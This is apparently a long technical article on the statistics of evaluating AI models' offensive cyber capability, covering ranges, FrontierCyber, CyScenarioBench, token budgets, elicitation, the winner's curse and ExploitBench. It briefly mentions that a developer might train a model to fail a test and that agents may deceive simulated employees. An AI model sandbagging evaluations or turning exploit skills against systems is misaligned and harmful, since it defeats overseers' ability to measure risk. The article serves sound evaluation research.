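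Zero Energy, like The Last Ones, is a sample of one for claims about company networks in general. If success rates on different networks were spread evenly from 0 to 1, then by Miller's formula, even unlimited attempts at one network would estimate the average success rate across networks with a standard error of about 29 percentage points.

Adding a network takes much more work than adding attempts, however. The range took five months to design, build and secure, whereas 12 attempts by GPT-6.2 Astra cost about $2,000 at the median price. Fuzzing researchers have the opposite problem, because they can download another test program for free but may need a day of computing for every run. Once AISI has several ranges as well secured as Zero Energy, it could learn more about the models' general ability from three attempts at each of four networks than from 12 attempts at one.

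## Comparing two models on many tasks: the FrontierCyber results

AISI had each model make about a dozen attempts at one network. The security company Irregular, working with OpenAI, tested GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on hundreds of separate tasks. Most came from the FrontierCyber suite, in which Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and Sol solved 34.

Each challenge in Irregular's *FrontierCyber* combines a real system (such as a phone, a router or a database), a security goal and a fixed starting position. Irregular plants no flaws and suggests no route. An agent proves success by retrieving a flag. Since nobody knows the solution in advance, Irregular predicts each challenge's difficulty from properties such as the programming language, the defenses and how closely experts have examined the code. It then sorts the challenges into Easy, Medium, Hard and Elite.

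Irregular also used two smaller suites. CyScenarioBench has ten long attack scenarios based on real incidents, according to Irregular's *CyScenarioBench*. Some include simulated employees the agent can try to deceive. The 22 Atomic Challenges are narrower tasks in network attacks, vulnerability research and avoiding detection.

### A gap of 23 points

Astra solved 38% of the FrontierCyber challenges and Sol solved 15%, a difference of 23 percentage points. The standard error of the difference between two independent success rates is √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n), which is 4.0 points here. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from about 15 to 31 points. If the models were equally good, chance would produce a gap this large less than once in ten million tests.

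This calculation makes three assumptions:

- The challenges are a random sample of similar ones, and success on one is unrelated to success on another.
- The two models' results are unrelated, as if each model had faced its own set of challenges.
- Both models had the same settings and the same number of attempts at each challenge.

Treating the models' results as unrelated probably makes the interval too wide, but treating the challenges as unrelated probably makes it too narrow. Irregular does not report the number of attempts, so "solved" could mean solved in a single attempt or in at least one of several.

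Evaluators also need to test the models on the same software at the same time, because developers keep changing it. In an earlier Irregular report, *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, Sol solved only 19 of 197 challenges, or 10%. Comparing Astra's score with that figure would have widened the gap to 28 percentage points.

One of Sol's successes shows how quickly a challenge can become easier. Developers had added a bug fix to a program's public code 55 minutes before the run began. Sol found the fix, determined that the installed version was still vulnerable and completed the challenge about four hours later. The fix would not have been available to a run on the previous day. Irregular's rules require models to be compared on the same version of the suite and at the same time. It tested Astra and Sol on the same version but does not say whether it tested them at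 the same time.

### Comparing the models challenge by challenge

Pairing the two models' results on each challenge would cancel out the variation in difficulty that affects both. Miller gives the standard error of a paired comparison as √(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2r × SE₁ × SE₂), where SE₁ and SE₂ are the models' separate standard errors and r is the correlation between their scores across tasks.

When the two standard errors are equal, pairing cuts the variance by a fraction r, so a correlation of 0.5 halves it. (Miller's worked example has an arithmetic slip that makes the saving one-third. With the correct figure, detecting a gap of 3 points with 80% power takes about 727 questions, not 969.)

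Calculating r requires the results for each challenge, which Irregular has not published. But the totals limit how much pairing could change the interval. Only challenges that exactly one model solved affect the comparison, and Astra must have solved 52 more of these than Sol.

| If Astra solved... | Solved only by Astra | Solved only by Sol | 95% interval for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| everything that Sol solved | 52 | 0 | 18 to 28 points |
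| nothing that Sol solved | 86 | 34 | 14 to 32 points |

Astra's lead is therefore clear whatever the overlap. For a gap of 8 points, the overlap could determine whether the result was significant, and Irregular could settle this by publishing the number of challenges that both models solved.

Repeated attempts at each task would make the comparison even more precise. If a test has 198 tasks with success rates spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the correlation between the models is 0.5, then by Miller's formula, going from one run per task to ten would reduce the smallest gap the test can reliably detect from about 13 points to about 7.

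### Challenges that share a system

Irregular describes FrontierCyber as a "matrix of environments and objectives", so several challenges can involve the same phone or database. An agent that finds one serious flaw in a phone might use it to read messages in one challenge and copy contacts in another. These two successes would be weaker evidence of general ability than successes on two unrelated systems.

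Clustered standard errors allow for this. For n tasks with scores sᵢ and an average score of s̄, Miller gives:

SE_clustered = √(SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄))

The sum covers every ordered pair of different tasks in the same cluster, such as two challenges on one phone. A pair adds to the sum when both scores are on the same side of the average and subtracts from it when they are on opposite sides. To compare two models, evaluators apply the same formula to the difference between the models' scores on each task.

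If every cluster has m tasks and the correlation within clusters is ρ, clustering multiplies the variance by about 1 + (m − 1)ρ. Suppose FrontierCyber's challenges came from about 45 systems, with five challenges on each and a correlation of 0.5. The factor would be 3, so the 226 challenges would give about as much information as 75 independent ones, and the interval for Astra's lead would widen to 9 to 37 points. Even with perfect correlation within each system, the interval would run from 5 to 41 points. The lead would become doubtful only if the challenges were concentrated on far fewer systems.

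Clustering is more severe in SRE-Bench, a test of whether models can work out how a compiled program functions without its source code. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the benchmark's 262 tasks are versions of 19 programs, or about 14 versions each. Sol solved 68.7% of the tasks within four attempts. The margin of error would be about 6 points if the tasks were unrelated, but about 21 points if all versions of a program were equally easy or hard for Sol.

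The true margin probably lies between these two. Clustering nearly doubled the standard error on one test Miller examined, which repeats 250 math questions in ten languages, but raised it by only 10% on a reading test. Evaluators therefore have to measure the effect instead of applying a standard correction. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) proposes using earlier results to plan how many separate sources and how many problems a test needs.

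### Ten scenarios and 22 tasks

Astra succeeded at least once on 9 of the 10 CyScenarioBench scenarios. The usual formula, the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, gives an interval of 71% to 109%. Astra also solved 20 of the 22 Atomic Challenges, for which the formula gives 79% to 103%. If a model solves all its tasks or none, the interval has zero width, which wrongly implies that even ten tasks can establish a rate with certainty.

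The formula relies on the central limit theorem, which says that averages of many independent results follow a bell curve. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) used 80,000 simulated data sets of 3 to 100 tasks to test intervals based on this theorem. Even with 100 tasks, intervals meant to capture the true rate 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time.

With ten tasks, the interval does much worse. If true success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1, every score from 0 to 10 is equally likely. Two of those 11 scores, 0 and 10, give an interval of zero width, which always misses the true rate, so the interval can contain it at most 82% of the time. Misses at the other scores lower this to about 77%.

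Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson method or a simple Bayesian one, which first treats all success rates as equally likely, then uses the results to calculate how probable each rate is. For 9 successes in 10, the Wilson interval is 60% to 98% and the Bayesian interval is 59% to 98%. For 20 in 22, the Wilson interval is 72% to 97%.

Miller recommends the usual formula but also suggests that new tests should have at least 1,000 questions, and Bowyer and colleagues would mostly accept the formula at that size. The disagreement matters for cyber tests because they are usually much smaller. It hardly matters for FrontierCyber's 226 challenges, since a method for comparing two rates based on Wilson intervals gives the same range for Astra's lead as the usual formula, 15 to 31 points.

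### Solved at least once or solved reliably

Solving "9 of 10 scenarios at least once" is a pass@k result. If an agent succeeds in a fraction p of its runs on a task, the chance of at least one success in k independent runs is:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

An agent with a 20% success rate fails five times in a row with probability 0.8⁵, or 33%, so its pass@5 is 67%.

Putting an observed success rate into this formula gives a biased estimate. The usual method instead takes n runs with c successes and calculates the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain at least one success, 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k). For 2 successes in 10 runs, this method gives a pass@5 of 78%, while putting in the observed rate of 20% gives 67%.

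Astra's average success rate on CyScenarioBench was 59%, and Sol's was 27%. If Astra had a 59% chance on every scenario, it would succeed at least once in five attempts on nearly all of them, so knowing that it solved 9 of 10 at least once adds little information beyond the average. The two figures also don't show how Astra's successes were spread across scenarios, which a defender would want to know. Astra might have succeeded about 66% of the time on each of nine scenarios, or every time on five and about 22% of the time on another four.

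OpenAI's average for a whole suite can't be converted to pass@k either, because tasks differ in difficulty. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, an article on the model's release, reports that Sol solved 55.9% of SRE-Bench tasks on the first attempt. If its chance of success had been 55.9% on every task, it would have solved 96% of them within four attempts. It actually solved 68.7%, so there must have been many tasks that it almost always solved and many that it almost never solved, where extra attempts helped little.

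Counting tasks solved at least once can reverse a ranking. Sol solved all 22 Atomic Challenges at least once in Irregular's earlier report, whereas Astra solved 20. But Astra averaged 100% in both network attacks and vulnerability research, while Sol averaged 94% and 85%. Astra's two unsolved tasks must therefore have been in evasion, where the models averaged 52% and 51%. Astra may have solved fewer tasks because it had fewer attempts or because the tasks changed between the reports.

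Sol's averages are also 4 to 6 points lower in the later report than in the earlier one, which gave it 98% in network attacks, 91% in vulnerability research and 56% in evasion. These drops are larger than Astra's one-point lead in evasion, which the later report sensibly calls "essentially unchanged".

On CyScenarioBench, the number of scenarios solved at least once is also weak evidence that Astra is better. OpenAI reports 9 of 10 for Astra and 6 of 10 for Sol, and Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.30. The averages are more informative because they use every attempt. The 32-point gap between them is significant if the standard deviation of the gaps on the ten scenarios is below about 45 points. That is plausible, but confirming it would require the results for each scenario.

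The 86 solved challenges show that Astra can find and exploit high-impact vulnerabilities on many systems. To support its conclusion that Astra can do so "consistently," Irregular would need to publish success rates over repeated attempts at the same challenge.

*Don't Pass@k* (2025) recommends replacing pass@k with an estimated success rate and a Bayesian interval, and adding runs until the interval is narrow enough. On math competitions, this method produced stable rankings with far fewer runs. Pass@k is still useful for judging the threat from attackers who can retry, as long as evaluators also report k and the single-attempt rate.

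The same work advises declaring a difference between models only when their intervals do not overlap. This rule is stricter than an ordinary test. For two equally precise 95% intervals, it reduces the false-positive rate from 5% to about 0.6%, but it also misses more real differences.

### Why Astra did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones

Success should fall as difficulty rises, but it did not do so consistently for either model.

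| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Chance could explain Astra's better result on Hard than on Medium. Apart from the seven Elite challenges, there were 219, and the percentages and totals fit a split of 43 Easy, 107 Medium and 69 Hard, although other splits are possible. On that split, Astra would have solved 32 Medium challenges and 27 Hard ones. The 95% interval for the difference in solve rates runs from 5 points in favor of Medium to 24 in favor of Hard (p = 0.21). The interval would be wider if some challenges were related, since a single flaw in one system might account for several of the Hard successes.

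The labels may also be wrong. Irregular warns that individual predictions can be inaccurate and checks them afterward against what models did. For phones, it starts with a difficulty score for similar software and multiplies it by factors for the device, the goal and the entry point. An error in any of these steps could put a challenge in the wrong group. Features that make a system hard for human experts, such as a large amount of unfamiliar code, may also matter less to an AI agent.

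The labels do carry some information, because Astra did much better on Easy challenges than on the rest, but Sol did almost equally well on the first three groups. This matters because Irregular defines a model's capability as the highest difficulty level it can reach. Success on a "Hard" challenge is good evidence that the model can break into that system, but weaker evidence that it has reached a general level of skill.

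Neither model solved any Elite challenges, but there were only seven. If Astra had the same 39% chance on them as on Hard ones, it would fail all seven about 3% of the time, so they were probably harder for it. Sol's chance on Hard challenges was 17%, and at that rate it would fail all seven 27% of the time, so its result shows little about whether Elite challenges were harder for it.

The same caution applies to small groups in other tests. Sandbox Bench, an internal OpenAI test, has 22 targets modeled on parts of the company's own systems. Astra broke into 10 and Sol into one, a clear difference (p = 0.004). Astra broke into four of five runtimes (software that executes other programs) and five of 14 file parsers, but these results don't establish that runtimes are easier for it (p = 0.14).

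### Statistical models that include task difficulty

Hierarchical models estimate the abilities of AI models and the difficulties of tasks together. A simple version is:

log(p/(1 − p)) = ability of the AI model − difficulty of the task

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success. Evaluators assume that task difficulties follow a bell curve and estimate its spread from the results. They can add a term for each system, so that five challenges on one phone do not count as five independent ones.

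In such a model, a fixed gap in ability produces different gaps in success rate on different tasks. If the ability gap is 1.2, Astra solves 77% of attempts at a task where Sol solves 50%, and 15% at a task where Sol solves 5%. The model also pulls estimates for small groups toward the overall pattern, which reduces the effect of luck.

In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) propose models of this kind for NIST, the US standards agency. Evaluators can use them to estimate how much of the variation in scores comes from each source and to identify unusually hard tasks. AISI has developed a Bayesian version for complex agent tests, including ones with fewer than 20 data points.

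NIST also wants evaluators to state which kind of accuracy they are estimating. Executive Gov defines "benchmark accuracy" as performance on a fixed set of questions and "generalized accuracy" as performance across the wider population of similar questions. The interval of 15 to 31 points is for the gap between the two models in generalized accuracy, and it is valid only if the 226 FrontierCyber challenges represent that wider population well.

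A hierarchical model can mislead if its assumptions are wrong. The simple version above would fit FrontierCyber poorly because it uses a single ability gap, which would hide how much the gap varied with difficulty. Astra's odds of success were about ten times Sol's on Easy challenges but only two to three times Sol's on Medium and Hard ones. Pulling estimates for small groups toward the average is also risky in a safety test, because it could understate a real and dangerous strength that appears in only a few tasks.

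Researchers disagree about how far to adopt Bayesian methods. Bowyer and colleagues favor them for small, clustered tests. In their simulations, the usual clustered standard errors also gave intervals that were too narrow, and only a Bayesian model that included the clusters worked well at every sample size. They also consider Fisher's exact test too conservative for small samples. Astra solved 9 scenarios at least once, and the other model solved 6. From these counts, their method gives a 93% probability that Astra's underlying rate is higher, which is more encouraging than Fisher's p-value of 0.30. But a 95% Bayesian interval for the difference would still include zero.

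Critics of Bayesian methods object that the answer depends on what evaluators assume before seeing the results. Bowyer and colleagues reply that they initially treat every success rate as equally likely, and that their intervals generally did at least as well as the usual ones even when this assumption was wrong. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), which introduces a statistics tool called evalstats, mostly keeps to conventional methods but acknowledges that one of the intervals it recommends is evidence for the Bayesian side. It treats the choice between Bayesian and conventional methods as far less important than reporting some measure of uncertainty, which Irregular's published results for Astra lack.

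## Settings that change the score: effort, tools and prompts

A confidence interval applies only to the settings that the evaluators used. In the 2018 fuzzing audit, AFLFast lost its lead on nm when it was given a valid seed file, and a longer time limit reversed another result. AI agents have similar settings. The prompt and tools determine where an agent starts and what it can try, and the token budget determines how long it can keep trying.

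### Changing one setting at a time

In January 2026, an international network of government testing bodies published an experiment on how much such settings matter. In *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), AISI, the EU AI Office and Australia ran two openly released models, labeled E and F, on two sets of CTF tasks, Cybench (40 professional-level tasks) and InterCode-CTF (79 easier ones).

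For the baseline, each model attempted every task ten times, or 1,190 runs per model. Each run had a temperature of 0.7 and a limit of 2.5 million tokens, and the agents had tools for running command-line (Bash) instructions and Python code. The testers then changed one setting at a time, again with ten runs per task. They tested the prompts at a temperature of 1.0, with a separate baseline.

| Change | Model E | Model F |
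|---|---|---|
| Temperature raised from 0.55 to 1.15 | InterCode score fell by about two-fifths | Little effect |
| Token limit doubled to 5 million | Almost no effect | Almost no effect on InterCode, no data for Cybench |
| Prompt asking for more reasoning | InterCode score fell from 67.5% to 62.0% | InterCode score fell from 56.5% to 55.6% |
| Prompt asking for step-by-step reasoning, with an example | InterCode score fell from 67.5% to 62.8% | InterCode score fell from 56.5% to 50.8% |
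| Bash or Python tool removed | Slight fall, larger without Bash | Slight fall |

When the testers fitted a hierarchical model to all the results, only temperature had a statistically clear effect, and only on Model E. The choice of benchmark mattered far more than any setting. (The list of key findings swaps the two models, but the detailed results agree that E was the one that declined.)

Model F may have handled high temperatures better because other settings limited its randomness. At each step, it could choose only from the 64 most likely tokens, narrowed to the smallest group that made up 95% of the total probability. Model E had no such limits, so a high temperature could make it pick very unlikely tokens. Using the same temperature therefore doesn't make two models equally random.

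The finding that prompts had "no significant effect" does not show that they are unimportant. Model E's InterCode score fell by 5.5 points with the first new prompt. The scores had a standard deviation of 4.5 points between attempts, and apparently less in the baseline, so the standard error of the difference is at most about 2 points. Chance would produce a fall this large only about 1% of the time. The hierarchical model seems not to have detected this because it estimated one effect for both models and both benchmarks, and scores on Cybench changed by at most 1.5 points. There were eight comparisons (two models, two benchmarks and two new prompts), so one result at the 1% level isn't conclusive.

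Removing a tool was a mild change because Bash and Python both stayed installed on the machine. Without the Python tool, the agents could start Python from the command line, and without the Bash tool, they could run commands from inside Python. On InterCode, working around the missing Python tool increased token use 13-fold for Model E and 120-fold for Model F. With a tighter token limit, the models might have solved far fewer tasks.

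Seah and colleagues also concluded that uncertainty stopped falling noticeably after five attempts per task. Miller's formula predicts this for a single score. On 79 tasks with success rates spread evenly from 0 to 1, going from five attempts to ten reduces the standard error only from 3.8 to 3.6 points. Extra attempts help more in a paired comparison of two settings. If a setting affects every task equally, going from five attempts to ten reduces the standard error of the comparison from 2.9 to 2.1 points, which makes the extra attempts worthwhile.

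### What the transcripts showed

Two models can fail in very different ways and get the same score. Model F abandoned the task in about 40% of its failed runs. Model E rarely abandoned the task, but in 55% of its runs it repeated nearly the same reasoning from one step to the next, compared with 4% for Model F.

This explains why doubling Model E's token budget hardly helped on Cybench, even though the model ran out of tokens in about 81% of its failed runs. The share of runs that hit the limit is therefore a poor guide to whether the limit is too low.

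Some failures were the testers' fault. The instructions for one InterCode task called a file "encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py", which directly caused four of ten attempts to fail. In another task, the agent could not download a file that the testers could open in an ordinary browser, and both models failed that task in all ten attempts.

A keyword search found signs of such technical trouble in 40% of Model F's failed InterCode runs and 13% of Model E's. An automated scan also flagged blocked internet access in almost all of the roughly 40 hardest tasks, but in few of the easier ones. Some tasks may therefore have been hard mainly because the test machine was offline. We can't count the affected runs as successes, because the scans make mistakes and a more capable agent could probably have found another way to solve these tasks. Still, the scans give a reason to think the scores were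 too low.

Other evaluators use transcripts for the same purpose. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes a study of 6,390 runs by nine models on 71 CTF tasks. The study was meant to catch problems that would undermine claims about what the models can do.

### More tokens, more successes

Models E and F stopped benefiting from extra tokens before 1 million, but stronger models can use far more. In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported on tests run with Irregular in which agents had up to 50 million tokens or 1,000 turns. Models released since November 2025 benefited from budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. Agents solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

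AISI found that the success rate rises roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling adds about the same number of percentage points. In its example, a model that solves 5% of tasks with 2 million tokens might solve 30% with 50 million. That is 4.6 doublings, or about 5.4 points per doubling. If the trend continued, reaching 50% would take around 650 million tokens. The same model could therefore score 5% or 30%, and a reader needs to know the budget to interpret either score.

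A low token limit reduces scores most on hard tasks, because the tokens an agent needs grow with the time a person would need. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model completed The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens. The limit also affects estimates of progress. With 2.5 million tokens, the best models could complete tasks that take a person about two hours with 80% reliability. With 50 million, the estimate was 14 hours, and the trend over the past year was about 60% steeper.

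The direction of this effect is clearer than its size. In May, AISI said its longest task would take an expert 12 hours and only six tasks took eight hours or more. The 14-hour figure is therefore probably an extrapolation beyond the data.

### Why a curve is better than a single score

Evaluators don't need separate runs for every token budget. As *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* explains, they can record how many tokens each run had used when it first succeeded. The run then counts as a success only at budgets of at least that size, and averaging over runs gives the success rate at each budget. A 24-hour fuzzing run similarly shows the result after six hours. This method assumes that the agent would have behaved the same way with a smaller budget, but it might have worked faster if the scaffold tells it how many tokens remain.

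A curve shows whether the test stopped too early. If success is still rising at the limit, the final score is only a lower bound for that setup. In April, AISI found that Mythos Preview was still making progress on The Last Ones at 100 million tokens. The later study used the newer checkpoint and five runs per model. Three of its five models were still improving there, while Mythos Preview had leveled off at a high score. On 71 CTF tasks, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens.

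However, the study counted a curve as "still improving" if it rose by at least 1 percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens, which is only 0.3 points for the last doubling. With five runs on one range, such a small rise could come from a single run. Evaluators should therefore report the size of the final rise and its uncertainty.

A curve also lets readers compare models at a budget that an attacker could afford. But the same number of tokens can cost much more with one model than with another. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with the open model DeepSeek V4-Pro, so an attacker could make about 71 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus. Cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes, accounts for both price and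 reliability. It usually falls at first as the budget grows, then rises when the extra tokens go mostly to runs that have already gone wrong.

How testers divide a token budget also affects the score. Ten runs of 10 million tokens use as many tokens as one run of 100 million, but on The Last Ones all ten short runs would have stopped before any model could finish. On tasks that need less work, several short runs may do better because each is another chance to succeed. A report should therefore give the limit per run as well as the total.

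Long runs are expensive, so evaluators often make fewer of them, which leaves the high-token end of the curve with the least evidence. Suppose 15 runs go up to 10 million tokens and three succeed. The testers continue only five of the 12 unsuccessful runs to 100 million tokens, and two of those succeed. Averaging whichever runs are available gives 20% at 10 million tokens, 0% just beyond it, and 40% at the end. A cumulative success rate can't drop like this, because extra tokens can't undo a success.

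Medical researchers face the same problem when patients leave a study early, and their methods for survival data would work here. At 10 million tokens, 80% of runs were still unsolved, and 60% of the unsolved runs that continued stayed unsolved. Multiplying the two gives 48% unsolved, so the estimated success rate is 52%. This works only if testers do not choose which runs to continue by how promising they look. Even then, the estimate is imprecise because only five runs continued past 10 million tokens.

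### Equal settings or the best settings for each model

Evaluators disagree about how much to adapt a test to each model. AISI keeps the settings fixed when it tracks progress over time, limiting agents to 2.5 million tokens and a simple scaffold. It acknowledges that this understates what the agents can do. However, fixed settings make it less likely that a difference between two models' scores comes from how they were tested.

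The other approach is to tune the setup until the model does as well as possible. METR (2024), a nonprofit that tests AI models, recommends using the best available tools and the highest-scoring version of the agent. It reasons that users will try many approaches, that a thief can modify a stolen model, and that a developer might have trained a model to fail the test. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* makes a similar case and cites research in which such tuning improved performance as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would.

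Fixed settings show which model does better under particular conditions, while tuning the settings shows how dangerous a model might be in the hands of a skilled and persistent attacker. Problems arise when evaluators use one kind of result for the other purpose. A low score with fixed settings is weak evidence that a model is safe, and a tuned new model may beat an untuned old one only because the testers worked harder on the new one.

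Fixed settings can also favor one model, as the temperature results for Models E and F showed. AISI did no model-specific tuning when it estimated that open models were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones. It says the lack of tuning probably led it to underestimate the open models slightly, in which case the gap is smaller than estimated and defenders have less time to prepare.

Tuning has its own weakness, because the score then depends on the testers' skill and patience. METR tries to reduce this dependence by separating failures that are easy to fix from real limits on ability. Refusals, software bugs and giving up with plenty of tokens left are considered easy to fix, so testers may fix them even during the final test. This would include Model F's tendency to give up. For real limits, such as faulty technical reasoning, testers may improve the agent on practice tasks but must accept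 any failures in the final test.

METR's guidelines also let testers count an easily fixed failure as a success. That seems too generous, since an agent that no longer gives up may still fail. Fixing the problem and repeating the run is more informative. METR had not tested the guidelines in a full evaluation and described them as reasoned guesses.

Evaluators with enough time can run every model with the same settings, then tune each model's settings using the same number of trial runs, and publish the two scores separately.

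### Why the best of several scores is too high

Tuning means trying several settings and keeping the best, whose score tends to be too high. This is known as the winner's curse. Suppose a tester tries five prompts, with ten runs of each, and the agent's true success rate is 30% with all of them. The best of the five scores will average about 47% by chance alone. With 100 runs of each prompt, it would still average about 35%.

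Running the winning prompt again and reporting only the new runs solves this problem. Luck in the first ten runs does not affect the new ones, so the new score will average 30%. If one prompt really is better, its advantage will remain.

The same caution applies to the joint exercise, where Model F had its highest success rate at a temperature of 0.55. Even if temperature had no effect, the highest of the five measured success rates would on average be about 1.2 standard errors above the true rate. The testers recommend choosing settings for each model with quick trials on a few representative tasks. This is sensible as long as the trial runs don't count toward the final score.

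Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, measured the winner's curse on 14 public benchmarks, where the selection is among competing models instead of prompts. They estimated that the top scores were between 0.09 and 3.86 percentage points too high, with an estimate of 0.9 points for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair tasks. The record on that benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, seven times by less than 0.9 points.

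This inflation shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks. All else being equal, a 40-task benchmark like Cybench would inflate the top score about 3.5 times as much as SWE-bench Verified does, or by roughly 3 points. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) tested whether noise alone accounts for the effect, using experiments in which a model repeatedly rewrote its own instructions and kept the best version. The gap between the measured and true gains was about as large as expected from noise alone.

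Repeating an evaluation on the same tasks corrects only for luck in the original runs. A tester who spends weeks adjusting a prompt on the same 40 tasks may end up with hints that help only on those tasks, and new runs on them would repeat the high score. The tester needs new tasks to support a claim about hacking ability in general. METR therefore recommends tuning on one set of tasks and scoring on another, and treats a much higher score on the first set as a warning sign.

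Cyber tests often have too few tasks to set many aside. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) suggests finishing the search first, then splitting a separate set of tasks many times. In each split, one part determines the weight of each remaining candidate and the other provides the score. The final result is the average over all splits. In the paper's experiments on a general knowledge test, this sometimes changed the conclusion about whether tuning had helped. The method would not work for a cyber range, which is a single task, so fresh runs are the best available check there.

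The winner's curse affects claims about how often an attack works. One genuine success still proves that the attack is possible, however many settings the testers tried first.

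## When a benchmark is learned rather than passed: LAVA-M and ExploitBench

A benchmark score can be too high because developers tuned a tool to the test or because a model's training data included the answers. Repeating the runs cannot correct this. Fuzzing researchers encountered the problem with LAVA-M, a set of four small programs with artificial bugs, and AI companies now face it with tests such as ExploitBench.

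### Bugs behind a four-byte check

The 2018 audit recommended testing fuzzers on programs with known bugs, but such collections are slow to build. Dolan-Gavitt, Hulin and colleagues, in *LAVA* (2016), cite earlier researchers who needed about six months to assemble 14 well-documented bugs. Their own tool, LAVA, can add a bug to a small program in about 15 seconds:

1. LAVA runs the program on a sample file and tracks where each byte of the file goes. It looks for bytes that the program copies into memory but hardly uses, so changing them does not affect what the program does.
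2. It finds a later operation that a wrong value would make unsafe, such as copying a block of memory.
3. It adds code that compares the unused bytes with a fixed value and corrupts the operation if they match.

Each bug comes with an input that triggers it, so researchers know exactly which bugs a fuzzer found and which it missed.

In LAVA-M, the fixed value is four bytes long. There are about 4.3 billion such values, so a fuzzer that changes bytes at random will almost never hit the right one. In an early test, a coverage-guided fuzzer spent five hours on each of 12 bugs of this kind and found none. It found 9 of another 12 bugs that any of 268 million values could trigger.

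Coverage feedback does not help with a check that compares four bytes at once, because a guess with three correct bytes fails in the same way as a guess with none. But if the program compares one byte at a time, each correct byte reaches new code, and the fuzzer keeps the input that got there. Finding all four bytes then takes at most 4 × 256 = 1,024 guesses. Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues pointed this out themselves and advised using a variety of checks in any full evaluation.

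Later fuzzers split the comparisons automatically. Others recorded the values the program compared as it ran, then pasted the expected value into the input. Pasting works especially well on LAVA-M because LAVA is designed to pick bytes that the program copies unchanged.

These techniques are useful on real programs too, since many file formats begin with a fixed value. Finding LAVA-M's bugs shows that a fuzzer can get past such checks, but little else, because LAVA-M has only one kind of bug. Its creators had also designed bugs with looser or two-part conditions, but these interfered with each other when several were in the same program. One of the four programs, `who`, reads a file format with many unused fields and received far more bugs than the others, so the total bug count mostly measures success on that program.

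By 2018, simple techniques could find every bug in LAVA-M, so it could no longer distinguish a good fuzzer from a very good one. Even so, 17% of the 150 later papers in the survey used it.

Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues had warned that public collections "rapidly become stale" because developers train their tools on them. *Large-Scale Automated Vulnerability Addition and the Search for Truth* (2016) describes a plan to avoid this by supplying new sets of unknown bugs on demand. But LAVA-M was a fixed public set, and it became stale as its creators had predicted.

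Newer benchmarks have more realistic bugs. Magma offers 138 real bugs in nine programs, according to *Fuzzing* (2022). *FIXREVERTER* (2022) describes a tool that finds code resembling a typical bug fix and undoes it, leaving the kind of mistake a programmer might have made.

### More coverage does not always mean more bugs

Another weakness of any list of known bugs is that it contains only bugs somebody has already found or planted, which may be unlike the ones that remain. Böhme, Szekeres and Metzman (2022), in *On the Reliability of Coverage-Based Fuzzer Benchmarking*, therefore ran the fuzzers first and identified the bugs afterward. They used FuzzBench to run ten fuzzers 20 times each on 24 programs, with 23 hours per run. The runs produced 341,595 bug reports. Software sorted these into 409 groups, which two professional engineers reduced to 235 separate bugs. In seven of the programs,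 no fuzzer found a bug.

The team tested whether researchers could measure coverage instead of bugs. Coverage and bugs found rose together, with an average rank correlation of 0.91, where 1 is a perfect match. But when the team ranked the ten fuzzers on each program by coverage and again by bugs, the correlation between the two rankings was only 0.50. Even among pairs of fuzzers that differed significantly on both measures, the fuzzer with higher coverage did worse at finding bugs on about 11% of programs.

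The two results are compatible because the 0.91 correlation reflects that a fuzzer both covers more code and finds more bugs the longer it runs. The fuzzer that covers the most code still need not find the most bugs, just as the tallest child in a class need not know the most words, even though children's height and vocabulary both grow with age.

Some of the disagreement may be noise, since the best fuzzer might also differ between two separate bug counts. Agreement between coverage and bugs improved as Böhme and colleagues included more runs, but hardly at all after 20 runs. A measure can therefore be good for tracking one tool's progress but unreliable for choosing between tools. The same could be true of the average number of steps an agent completes in a cyber range.

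### How ExploitBench works

*EXPLOITBENCH* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tests whether an agent can turn a known, already repaired flaw into a working attack. It uses 41 flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome and many other programs. The agent gets the vulnerable source code, a short description of the flaw, and the developers' fix, which reveals where the flaw is. It does not get an example attack.

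The grader checks for 16 capabilities in five tiers:

- reaching the faulty code
- triggering the bug
- reading and writing memory inside V8's protective sandbox
- reading and writing memory outside the sandbox
- taking control of the program

The highest capability is arbitrary code execution, or running instructions of the attacker's choice. Scoring models by the capabilities they reach gives much more information than a pass or fail. In the main experiment, published in May 2026, eight publicly available models nearly always reached the faulty code, but none achieved code execution. Claude Mythos Preview achieved it on 18 of the 41 flaws. By September, OpenAI was reporting a score of 100% for GPT-6 Astra, even at the lowest reasoning effort it tested.

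Many of these flaws have published explanations, which a model may have seen in training. To stop agents from copying an old attack, the grader changes memory locations and secret values in each of three rounds, and an attack must work in all three. In the main experiment, none of the 429 submitted programs that contained fixed addresses earned credit.

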